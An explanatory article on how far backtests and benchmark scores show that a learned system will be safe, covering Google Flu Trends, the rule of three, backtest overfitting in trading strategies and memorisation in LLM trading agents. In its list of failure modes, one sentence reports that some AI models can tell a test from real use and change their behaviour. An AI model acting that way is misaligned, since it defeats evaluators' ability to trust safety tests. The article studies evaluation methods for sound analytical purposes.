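# Backtests and benchmark results as evidence that a learned system will be safe

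## What a backtest or a benchmark can show

A backtest runs a system on past data to see how it would have done at the time. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Banks, hospitals, carmakers and AI companies use one or the other, often both, before they deploy a learned system. A learned system is a program whose makers fit its behaviour to data instead of writing every rule themselves. The term covers anything from a formula with two fitted numbers to a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots.

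People often treat a good result on a backtest or benchmark as evidence that a learned system will be safe to use. The strength of that evidence depends partly on statistics, such as the number of test cases, and partly on what changes between the test and real use. Both matter in the history of Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in November 2008 and shut down in 2015.

### Google Flu Trends

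The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects weekly reports from doctors on influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or a sore throat. It publishes the share of visits made by these patients after a delay of one to two weeks. Google's engineers wanted to estimate the same share from search queries, with a delay of about a day.

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, started from the 50 million most common queries in the United States and used no medical knowledge to narrow them down. For each query they computed its share of all searches, week by week, in each of nine regions. They then tested how well that share alone could reproduce the CDC's figure, with a linear model:

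logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

P is the percentage of doctor visits for flu-like illness and Q is the query's share of searches. The function logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x), β₀ and β₁ are the two numbers to fit, and ε is the error. Fitting this model for each of 50 million queries in each of nine regions produced 450 million models.

For this step the team had 128 weeks of data per region. They fitted each model on 96 of the weeks, checked it against the other 32, and rotated until every week had been used as a check. Then they ranked the queries by how closely the estimates followed the CDC's figures, and tried summing progressively more of the top ones. The sum of the top 45 did best. All 45 were related to flu, such as remedies, symptoms or complications like pneumonia. Of the next 55 queries, 19 were unrelated. "High school basketball" ranked high because its season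 coincides with flu season. The fit fell steeply once the sum included query 81, "oscar nominations".

The team had also set aside 42 later weeks, from March 2007 to May 2008, as held-out data, which developers use only to test a model, not to fit it. The estimates for those weeks had a mean correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures (a correlation of 1 means that two curves rise and fall exactly in proportion). The lowest correlation for any region was 0.92. The mean was lower, at 0.90, for the weeks used to fit the model. Preliminary versions also ran live during the 2007–08 season, and the team sent their estimates to the CDC every week.

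This was a careful backtest. The 0.97 is an out-of-sample result, meaning the data behind it played no part in building or choosing the system. The scores used to choose 45 queries do not meet that standard, although Ginsberg and colleagues also call them out-of-sample. Each individual fit left out the weeks it was scored on, but the team chose 45 queries because that number did best on those weeks.

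Deployment, which engineers also call production, is use by real users rather than testing. Flu Trends had been deployed for less than six months when a new influenza virus, H1N1 or "swine flu", reached the United States in the spring of 2009. In *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) measured how much illness the spring wave added above the seasonal baseline, of which Flu Trends detected about 3%.

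*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, looked for the reasons. Almost half of the search volume in the model came from queries about flu complications and their symptoms. In 2009 people searched for bronchitis and pneumonia less than the model's makers would have expected from the level of illness, while searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to track the CDC's figures well. The outbreak also began in spring, and people may use different search terms when they fall ill in warm weather.

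Developers built the original model on five years of data that contained only seasonal flu. These came from a single regime, a period in which the process that produces the data stays roughly the same. The pandemic began a new regime, which caused distribution shift, a difference between the cases on which developers tested a system and the cases it later handles.

In September 2009 Google replaced the model with one that used about 160 queries and was fitted to data that included the first months of the pandemic. When it was run on the spring of 2009, the new model detected 94% of the excess illness that the old one had missed. This was also a backtest, but it is weak evidence because the data used to fit the model included those weeks. In later use the new model erred in the other direction, with estimates that were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013.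 Olson and colleagues found that its estimate of excess illness for the 2012–13 season was 2.7 times the CDC-based one, and Nature's *When Google got flu wrong* reported that its estimate of the Christmas peak was almost double the CDC's.

Olson and colleagues compared the two periods for both models using R², the share of the week-to-week variation in the official figures that the estimates account for.

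| Area | Original model, fitting period | Original model, afterwards | Updated model, fitting period | Updated model, afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Mid-Atlantic states | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| New York City | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

For the original model, the "afterwards" period runs to August 2009 and includes the 42 held-out weeks on which it had done so well. The comparison behind the New York collapse is partly unfair, because it compares estimates for the whole state with emergency visits in the city. The updated model did better in New York in later use than in its fitting period, so a drop is common but not inevitable.

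Researchers disagree about how inaccurate the service was. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, found smaller errors than earlier studies had suggested. They also showed that a simple correction, based on the previous three weeks of CDC figures and search estimates, would have cut the squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's own first releases. So the searches contained information about flu, but it was a mistake to assume that a relationship fitted once would hold until the next refit.

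### From "it did well there" to "it will be safe here"

Flu Trends was meant to supplement the CDC's reports, and a week of bad estimates did limited damage. The stakes are higher when people make the same inference about a hospital alarm or a self-driving car, that it will be safe in use because it did well on the test. This inference can fail in at least six ways.

- The test may contain too few cases. Forty-two weeks in nine regions gave Google 378 data points, but they covered little more than one flu season. As evidence of how the model would cope with an unusual season, that is close to a sample of one.
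- The developers may have picked the winner from many versions. Some of a winner's score is luck, and the resulting inflation, the selection effect, grows with the number of candidates (finance has formulas for its size). Among 50 million queries, some will match a few winters of flu data by chance, or because they too peak in winter.
- Information may leak into the test that the system could not have in real use. The CDC revises its figures for weeks as late reports come in. A backtest of a flu forecast that starts from last month's final figures therefore uses reports that nobody had at the time, and Kandula and Shaman criticise most earlier studies of Flu Trends for ignoring those delays.
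- The regime may change, as it did in 2009. Held-out data from the old regime gives no warning, because it resembles the data for fitting in exactly the respect that is about to change.
- The test may measure something else. Researchers call the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after its construct validity. Flu Trends estimated doctor visits for flu-like illness, which, as Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues (2011), in *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States*, point out, need not go along with actual influenza infections.
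- The people or the system under measurement may react. News of a severe flu season can send healthy people to the search engine, a danger that Ginsberg and colleagues had mentioned in 2009, and Google itself changed what people typed when it began to suggest further search terms in 2011. Some AI models can now tell a test from real use and alter their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press notice for an international expert review.

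More test cases of the same kind help against bad luck and small samples. They don't fix leakage, a change of regime, or a test that measures the wrong property. This is easy to overlook because sample size is the only one of these issues with a simple formula.

### What a clean result rules out

A clean result is a test in which no failure occurred. Suppose that every use of a system fails with the same probability p, independently of all the others. The probability of n uses in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that a clean result leaves reasonably open, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

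(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the test would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one failure. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper confidence bound, and they call this shortcut for calculating it the rule of three. It works well for n above about 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications.

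If a system completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If people use the system a million times a day, the test can't rule out 3,000 failures a day. A system that fails once in a thousand uses would pass the same test 37% of the time. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developers would need three million trials without a failure.

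*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) proposes the same calculation for language models, in which the expected number of failures is the number of queries times the failure rate per query. Models with similar benchmark scores can differ by a factor of ten or more in expected failures. The result also depends heavily on what counts as a failure. In the study, GPT-OSS, an openly available OpenAI model, produced gibberish in 6.1% of its answers and Google's Gemma produced almost none, but Gemma failed to refuse in 14.1%. Evaluators therefore have to decide whether gibberish is a safety failure before they start counting.

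The bound is easy to misread as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for radiology that 167 patients have received without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. The old agent causes such reactions in 0.15% of patients, and hardly anyone would expect the new one to be twelve times as dangerous. Using a prior judgement centred on the old agent's risk, Winkler and colleagues calculate an expected risk of 0.022%, with a 95% chance that the true figure is below 0.11%.

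They also describe a case in which a conservative estimate of a test's false-alarm rate is misleading because it makes the danger look smaller. Smith's newborn daughter was the first child to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the false-alarm rate is at its upper bound of 3/13,000, the chance that she really had the disorder is 1.8%. With a best estimate of the false-alarm rate, it is 5.3%.

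The objection is sound wherever an older product supplies a sensible prior judgement. It is weaker for a new kind of AI system, because people disagree about that very judgement, and an optimistic developer can choose one that makes any clean result look reassuring. Drug regulators require the rule of three for side effects that no trial has found, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, even though the rule can overstate how common those effects are.

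In other respects, the rule is too lenient. It assumes independent trials, but a thousand test questions written from fifty templates amount to fewer than a thousand independent trials. It also assumes that the test has the same mix of cases as real use and that the testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly and for how long researchers looked for harm whenever a study reports "zero events". If the testers notice only a fraction d of failures, the bound becomes 3/(n × d). If they miss half the failures, the 1,000 clean trials above are compatible with 6,000 failures a day.

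Testing a language model on each question only once is a further weakness, because the model can answer the same question differently the next time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) put identical questions to models repeatedly and found that estimated failure rates started near zero and rose with the number of repeats before levelling off.

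### Average performance and safety

Most tests turn up some errors, and their results are usually averages, such as the percentage of correct answers or the mean error. An average is enough if all mistakes are about equally serious. But a system with a good average can still be unsafe, because the harm may come from a small group of cases that barely affect the average.

A medical chatbot that answers 94% of questions correctly can be more dangerous than one that answers 92% correctly, if one in twenty of its mistakes is dangerous and all of the other chatbot's mistakes are harmless. The higher-scoring chatbot would give dangerous answers to 0.3% of questions, or 3,000 a day if it received a million questions a day. Correcting all of those answers would raise its score by 0.3 percentage points. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, chance alone moves a score of 94% by about 0.75 points in either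 direction, so the improvement would be too small to distinguish from chance.

A plain accuracy score treats a dangerous wrong answer the same as a harmless one. The remedy is to weight errors by the damage they do, which requires someone to judge the possible errors. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), an evaluation of 34 models, did this for 200 questions with 865 answer options in total. It labels 289 of the options as high-risk errors and 85 as unsafe answers.

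Averages over time can hide trouble in the same way. Cook and colleagues report that the original Flu Trends model had a correlation of 0.91 with the CDC's figures from March to December 2009, which looks as good as its record before the pandemic. For the spring wave alone the correlation was 0.29, but the much larger autumn wave dominated the overall figure. Even the 0.29 depends on the choice of weeks and of measure. Cook and colleagues left out two weeks of intense media coverage, while Olson and colleagues give an R² of 0.91 for the early wave, even though the same model registered 3% of the excess illness. The R² can be that high because correlation measures whether two curves move together, regardless of their heights.

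People who used Google Flu Trends for early warning needed it most in the first weeks of a new virus. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports only two serious misestimates in five years, when the service missed the spring wave of 2009 and when it overestimated flu in 2012–13, and notes that both came "at critical times".

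## Trading strategies chosen by backtest

Google's engineers kept 45 search queries out of 50 million because those 45 fitted past flu seasons best. Investment firms often choose trading strategies, which are sets of rules for buying and selling, the same way. One popular type holds a share whenever its average price over the last m days is above its average over the last n days, with m smaller than n. A program tries many pairs of m and n on old prices, and the developer keeps the pair that would have done best.

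Researchers in finance have derived formulas for the selection effect that comes from choosing the best of many backtests, and they have tracked hundreds of strategies after their backtests ended. A bad strategy loses money and rarely endangers anyone, but the same reasoning applies to any score developers use to pick the best of many versions of a system.

### The Sharpe ratio and its error

Investors commonly rank strategies by the Sharpe ratio. It divides a strategy's average excess return (what it earns beyond a riskless investment such as a government note) by the standard deviation of those returns, which measures how widely they swing. With q returns a year, an average excess return μ per period and a standard deviation σ, the yearly ratio is

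SR = (μ/σ) × √q

A strategy that earns 5% a year above the riskless rate, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

A backtest gives only an estimate of this ratio. Over y years it contains q × y returns. If these are independent, their average has a standard error of σ/√(q × y). Dividing by σ and multiplying by √q gives the error of the yearly ratio:

standard error of SR ≈ 1/√y

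This result is for a strategy with no skill, whose true ratio is zero. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) gives a general formula, √((1 + SR²/(2q))/y), which barely differs from it for daily returns. In the zero-skill result, the number of returns per year cancels out, so moving from daily to hourly prices adds data without reducing the error, which shrinks only with more years.

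Over five years the standard error is 0.45, so a Sharpe ratio of 1 is about 2.24 standard errors above zero. Only one worthless strategy in 80 would do that well by luck. *Backtesting* explains that the usual threshold for a single test is 2.0, so this result would count as statistically significant. It also warns that the threshold is useless for someone who has tested a hundred candidates, because a few will exceed it by chance.

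### The best of many worthless strategies

Multiplying a worthless strategy's Sharpe ratio by √y gives a random draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If Z⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of such draws falls, then on average one draw in N lies above Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N). The largest rescaled Sharpe ratio among N worthless strategies should therefore be somewhere near that value.

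Its average is a little higher, because the largest draw occasionally lands far out. For large N, the maximum follows a known curve, the Gumbel distribution. Bailey and colleagues use the mean of that curve to get

E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))

where γ ≈ 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant and e ≈ 2.718. Dividing by √y turns the result back into a yearly Sharpe ratio. For 45 independent variations and five years of data:

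E[max] ≈ 0.423 × 2.01 + 0.577 × 2.40 ≈ 2.24

2.24/√5 ≈ 1.0

A developer who tries 45 worthless variations on five years of prices can therefore expect a best Sharpe ratio of about 1. At least one of the 45 reaches 1 in about 44% of such searches, so Bailey and colleagues overstate the odds when they call such a result "almost guaranteed". The best ratio still averages about 1 because some winners score well above it.

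Solving for y gives what they call the minimum backtest length for a target Sharpe ratio S:

y ≈ (E[max]/S)², which is always less than 2 × ln(N)/S²

The formulas give these values:

| Independent variations | Expected best Sharpe ratio, 1 year of data | Expected best Sharpe ratio, 5 years of data | Minimum backtest length for S = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.9 years |
| 45 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 5.0 years |
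| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 years |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 10.6 years |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 23.7 years |

The first few variations tried inflate the best backtest result the most. Seven are enough to produce a Sharpe ratio of about 1 by luck on two years of data, while going from a thousand variations to a million only slightly more than doubles the length of data required. At the "minimum backtest length", luck alone is still expected to reach the target Sharpe ratio, so a longer backtest is necessary but not sufficient.

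The formula also assumes that the variations are independent, which they seldom are. Bailey and colleagues generated about four years of random daily prices and searched 8,800 combinations of four settings: the day of the month to enter the market, how long to stay in, the loss at which to get out, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best combination entered on the 11th business day and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A test that ignored the search gave a less than 1% chance that its true ratio was below zero.

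If all 8,800 variations had been independent, the expected best score would have been 1.9. A score of 1.27 is about what 100 independent variations would produce. The variations overlap because a strategy that holds for four days, for example, makes much the same trades as one that holds for five. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) therefore uses the effective number of independent trials in its correction, not the number of settings tried. This is reasonable, but someone has to estimate the effective number, and a low estimate makes the best strategy look better.

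Held-out data can expose an overfitted strategy if it played no part in the search. *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar demonstration on random prices, in which the winning strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 1.59 to −0.18 on the half of the data that the search had not used. That check was valid because a program ran it only once. A human developer usually knows what markets did in the held-out years, and can try another strategy if the first one fails there, which makes the held-out data part of the search.

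Held-out periods are also short. An annualized Sharpe ratio estimated from one year of data has a standard error of 1. If a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is 0.5, it takes 16 years of data for that value to be two standard errors above zero. Leinweber and Sisk, praised in the 2014 paper, avoided the problem of prior knowledge by presenting a strategy at a conference and promising to publish its results on the next six months of data. Nobody could have fitted the strategy to those months, but the standard error over six months is 1.4.

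### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for the number of trials and for returns that do not follow a bell curve. It starts with a threshold, the score that the best of N worthless strategies would reach on average:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials. If the variations are nearly identical, their ratios are close, so V is small and the threshold is low.

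The next step measures how far the winner is above the threshold, in standard errors, and converts the distance into a probability:

DSR = Z[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skew × SR + (kurt − 1)/4 × SR²)]

Z(x) is the share of the standard normal distribution below x, and T is the number of returns. The Sharpe ratios are per period, such as a day, not annualized. Skewness (skew) is negative when large losses are more common than large gains. Kurtosis (kurt) is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme returns are more frequent. A strategy that earns small steady profits and occasionally loses a lot has negative skewness and high kurtosis. Both enlarge the denominator, so the same lead over the threshold gives a lower result.

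A deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.5 means that the winner did exactly as well as the expected best of N worthless strategies. Researchers usually require 0.95. The deflated ratio is the probability that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio equals that expected best would have scored lower than the winner did, not the probability that the winner has skill.

*From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) applies the correction to bets on the gap between PepsiCo's and Coca-Cola's share prices. The best of 901 trading policies had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.28 and a deflated value of 0.423, which means it did slightly worse than would be expected from luck. The calculation leaves out the COVID-19 period, and the count of 901 does not account for that choice.

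With little data, the threshold can become almost impossible to pass. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) had 139 test days and recorded 545 trials, which put the threshold at 0.26 per day, or about 4 per year. None of its strategies came close. Even an excellent strategy, with a true yearly ratio of 2, would almost certainly have failed, so failing the test doesn't show that a strategy is worthless.

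The calculation requires N, the number of strategies tried, which developers seldom report. The 2014 paper on backtest length compares this omission to an old fraud. A swindler e-mails 1,024 people a forecast for next month's stock market, "up" to half of them and "down" to the rest. Each month he writes again only to those who received the correct forecast, splitting them in half the same way. After ten months, one person has seen ten correct forecasts in a row. An investor who sees a backtest without a trial count is in much the same position as that person, even if the developer is honest and has forgotten the failures.

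One remedy is to have the software count the trials. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, built a system in which a language model composes trading strategies and the software logs every evaluation. The evaluation rejected every strategy the model discovered, in searches of up to 100 candidates, but passed simple buy-and-hold portfolios. If a person writes down a single hypothesis in advance, this scheme hardly deflates the result, because N, the number of trials, is 1.

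### The probability of backtest overfitting

The deflated Sharpe ratio applies to the winning strategy's score. In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2015) test the selection method by checking whether the strategy that performs best on one part of the history also does well on the rest.

1. Put the returns of all N variations in a table, with a row for each day and a column for each variation.
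2. Cut the rows into 16 consecutive blocks of equal length.
3. Choose eight of the blocks and find the variation with the highest Sharpe ratio on them.
4. Rank that winner among all N variations on the other eight blocks. Express the rank as a number ω between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), and compute λ = ln(ω/(1 − ω)), which is negative when the winner lands in the bottom half.
5. Repeat for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight blocks out of 16. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which λ is zero or less.

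If all the variations are worthless, the winner on one half should fall below the median on the other about 50% of the time. A rate near zero means that the winner on one half almost always beats the median on the other. The two halves are equally long, and each set of eight blocks is used once to choose a variation and once to check it. According to *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* (2020), this symmetry ensures that a drop in performance comes from overfitting rather than arbitrary differences between the two data sets.

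To use this method, the reviewer needs the number of trials and the full series of returns for every variation, including those the developer threw away. Leaving out the bad ones changes the median that the winner is compared with. The 12,870 splits also share most of their data, so they amount to far fewer than 12,870 separate tests. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) criticises the method's inventors for not looking into this overlap. The method also only ranks the variations against each other, so a winner can beat the median on every split and still lose money if all the variations lose money.

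Neither correction can detect leakage or a new regime. Gencay deliberately included a strategy that used future prices, and it passed both corrections with a Sharpe ratio of 35. The backtest software is another source of error. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) points out that a strategy can pass every such correction and still have a materially different Sharpe ratio when another backtest program runs it.

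### How strategies did after the backtest

Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez compared backtests with live results for 215 strategies that investment banks had developed and promoted. The backtests covered 10.7 years on average and the live periods 4.6 years. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* reports a median fall in Sharpe ratio of 73%. Only 18 strategies matched or beat their backtest, and 65 had a negative ratio in live trading. The fall was more than 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest, as would be expected from overfitting, since a complex strategy has more settings to try.

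LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* reports a median Sharpe ratio of 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live. Over 10.7 years, a ratio of 1.20 is 3.9 standard errors above zero. By a rough calculation, a bank would have to try about 13,000 independent worthless variations to expect the best one to score that high. If the true ratio was 0.31, only the remaining 0.89 has to come from luck, and about 300 variations are enough, which a bank's computer can easily run. The figures are therefore consistent with strategies that had some value and backtests that were heavily selected, though outsiders can't check this without knowing how many variations were tried.

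Selection among variations is probably not the only cause. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) studied 1,726 strategies that ten institutions marketed between 2009 and 2025. After each strategy was adjusted to a volatility of 10% a year, the average return fell from 4.1% in the last year before launch to 1.0% in the first year after it (Sharpe ratios of 0.41 and 0.10).

Liu then compared each strategy with the average of others of the same type. On this measure, results before launch barely predicted results after it. Strategies also deteriorated more if their type had been doing unusually well at launch, with a gap of over four percentage points between the top and bottom fifths of launches. Much of the profit in these backtests therefore came from the period and was shared by similar strategies, so correcting for the number of trials would not remove it. Liu works for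 the asset manager that supplied the data. The returns are before trading costs, so investors would have seen a larger drop.

Bailey and colleagues argued in 2014 that good results from an uncontrolled search can even predict losses. In their simulations, this happened when returns tended to reverse, so that a lucky run in one half of the data brought a setback in the other. But the bank strategies' median Sharpe ratio stayed positive, and LeCompte, in *Alternative Beta Live*, reports a ratio of 0.88 for 349 of them from 2008 to 2017. The accompanying return of 0.80% a year implies very low volatility, so the ratio is probably for a pooled portfolio, in which the swings of individual strategies partly cancel out. The ratio for strategies that trade shares was only 0.21.

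The other large comparison comes from Quantopian, a website where amateurs and professionals wrote and backtested trading programs. In *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) compared the backtests of 888 of these programs with their performance over at least six months of later data. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. The gap between backtest and later results was larger for strategies that users had backtested more times.

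The first of these findings is less damning than it sounds. Over six months, luck alone gives measured Sharpe ratios a standard deviation of 1.4. If the true ratios of the 888 programs had a standard deviation of 0.5, even knowing them all exactly would explain only about 11% of the variation in the measured ones. The link with the number of backtests is better evidence of overfitting, because noise in the later data would not produce it.

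A user on Quantopian's forum described how their strategy had won the site's first contest. They had searched the web for lists of shares that did well during the backtest period and told the program to buy those. The strategy did very well in the one-month contest, then very badly when the market declined. Counting trials would not have revealed the problem, because the choice of shares relied on information about the future.

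### Why risk may persist when profit does not

Some features of the Quantopian backtests did help predict later performance, including volatility, maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak to a later low) and whether the strategy hedged. A machine-learning model that combined many such features explained 17% of the variation in later performance among held-out strategies. A portfolio chosen with this model did significantly better than a portfolio of the strategies with the highest backtest Sharpe ratios.

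Wiecki and colleagues' result concerns the prediction of performance, but a likely reason for it is that risk itself is more stable than profit. Part of the difference is statistical, because the same data give a more precise estimate of volatility than of average profit. For a strategy with a volatility of 10% a year and five years of daily returns (1,260 in all), the standard error of the average yearly return is 10/√5, or 4.5 percentage points, which is larger than most of the profits that people hope to find. The standard error of the volatility is about 10/√(2 × 1,260), or 0.2 points. More frequent data reduces the error in volatility but not in profit. Real returns have more extremes than this calculation assumes, and quiet and turbulent days come in clusters, so the true error in volatility is larger, though still far smaller than the error in profit.

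Risk also depends heavily on how the developer built the strategy. The returns of a strategy that borrows to buy three stocks will swing more than those of one that holds 300 stocks and hedges against a fall in the market, both before and after launch. Profit depends on other traders leaving an opportunity open, and they may close it once they find it. But Liu's evidence for this crowding is limited, because the number of similar strategies launched in the same year did not predict the average decline.

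Another reason is that developers mostly select for high profit or a high Sharpe ratio, so luck inflates those numbers most. Risk measures lose this protection when developers select for low risk, and a low drawdown found that way deserves as little trust as a high profit. The contest winner, for example, had also tuned one setting to minimise the drawdown in the backtest, and found that the drawdown was very sensitive to it while the Sharpe ratio hardly changed.

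In the forum discussion, Wiecki and Jessica Stauth, a co-author, defended more modest uses of backtests. A backtest can show whether a strategy is built as intended, for example whether it is hedged against the market, and it can expose programming errors and ideas that would plainly have lost money. The inflated profit matters little for these uses. The measured risk is useful too, as long as the future resembles the years in the backtest. A strategy can have a small maximum drawdown simply because its backtest contains no crisis. Banks' forecasts of their own losses before 2008 had the same weakness.

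## Language models that trade

An LLM trading agent is a program that asks a large language model (LLM) what to buy and sell. At each decision, it sends the model a prompt containing prices, indicators and news. The model replies with a list of orders, which the program passes to a broker or, in a backtest, to a simulator. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a loop of perception, memory, reasoning and execution, because the results of past trades feed into later decisions. Many systems add other components around the model. FinMem stores past events in a layered memory, and TradingAgents splits the work among several agents with roles such as analyst, trader and risk manager.

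Developers have reported very strong backtests for these agents. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026) gives Sharpe ratios between 5.60 and 8.21 for TradingAgents, but the test covered only three months in early 2024, when the three stocks it traded were rallying. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a rerun on five stocks over a full year, in which the Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before trading costs and 0.22 after them. FinMem's reported gain of 23% on Microsoft shares became a loss of 22% in a slightly different test window with costs included.

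Any strategy's backtest can be unreliable if it covers too short a period or leaves out trading costs. With a language model, the training data may also include text about the test period.

### Memory of the test period

A model's training cutoff is the date its training data ends. A model with a cutoff in 2025 has learned from news reports and market commentary about 2022, much of it written with hindsight. A backtest on 2022 can therefore leak the outcome even if every headline in the prompt has the right date. Holding out data from 2022 doesn't help, because even if the agent's developer never uses it when choosing prompts and settings, the company that trained the model already has.

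Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured this memory by asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. The rank correlation between its guesses and the actual moves was 0.69, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relationship. Luna got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For windows after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.55, so it may have been zero. Other models recalled less of 2022, with correlations of 0.52 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.06 for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta.

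A model that can recall the answers in a quiz doesn't necessarily use them when it trades. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether this recall affects trading results. They ran five published agents, including FinMem and TradingAgents, on GPT-4o, whose cutoff is October 2023. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 stocks for six months before the cutoff (April to September 2021) and six months after it (July to December 2024). The market returned 13.79% in the first period and 13.35% in the second, so the overall market could not explain a difference in the agents' results. All five agents did much worse after the cutoff, with Sharpe ratios 51% to 62% lower and total returns 50% to 72% lower.

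Two periods are a small sample. By the formula in the previous section, a Sharpe ratio measured over half a year has a standard error of 1.4, and the difference between two such ratios has a standard error of 2.0, so a fall from 3 to 1.5 could easily be due to chance. Five agents' results fell together, but the agents used the same model on the same stocks and days, so they are not five independent tests. Similar index returns also don't guarantee similar conditions, since different stocks may have led the market in 2021 and 2024. Xu and colleagues argue more generally that a decline after the cutoff cannot by itself identify memorization, because the market changes along with the model's knowledge.

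Li and colleagues also altered the agents' inputs, for example by removing an earnings report or replacing the price history with a random one. Between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same. They interpreted this as a sign that the agents were reciting memorized material, but an agent that tends to buy regardless of its inputs would give the same result without having memorized anything.

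The paper's best evidence comes from an experiment on two small open models. The researchers trained the models further on market data from 2020 to 2022, then tested them on the first half of 2022, which that data covered. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other. On data that neither had seen, accuracy fell by about a fifth. The market period was the same before and after the extra training, so a change in the market can't account for the gain. This shows that memorization can inflate a backtest a great deal, but not how much of the five agents' decline it explains.

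A second study, *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026), tested agents on 598 earnings announcements by large US companies. Given only a company's ticker symbol and the dates, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly predicted the direction of the stock's reaction for 59.2% of the announcements before its training cutoff and 53.3% of those after it. An agent based on Google's Gemini, when shown the company's name, earned 32.6 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per announcement before its cutoff and lost 25.5 after it. The gain disappeared when Wang hid the names, which is better evidence of memory than the before-and-after comparison alone. But this gain was the largest among many combinations of model and condition, so some of it is probably luck.

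### News that arrives too early

The test data can also leak future information. News databases often store headlines by calendar date, and a backtest then matches each date's headlines with that date's closing price. US stock exchanges close at 16:00 New York time, so if a company announces good results at 16:05, the backtest pairs the headline with a price from five minutes earlier.

Suppose the stock closed at $100, then opened and closed at $104 the next day. A backtest that matches news to prices by date buys at $100 and records a 4% profit. A real trader who bought at the next open would have paid $104 and earned nothing.

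Wang measured this error by applying a simple trading rule to 2026 data. The rule buys a stock for one day after a headline about better-than-expected results or a raised outlook. After worse-than-expected results or a lowered outlook, it sells the stock short, which is a bet that the price will fall.

| | Headlines joined by calendar date, traded from close to close | Headlines replayed by publication time, traded from the next open |
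| --- | --- | --- |
| Trades | 444 | 458 |
| Average return per trade | +32.0 basis points | −6.7 basis points |
| Average for the 178 headlines published after the close | +103.0 basis points | −8.3 basis points |

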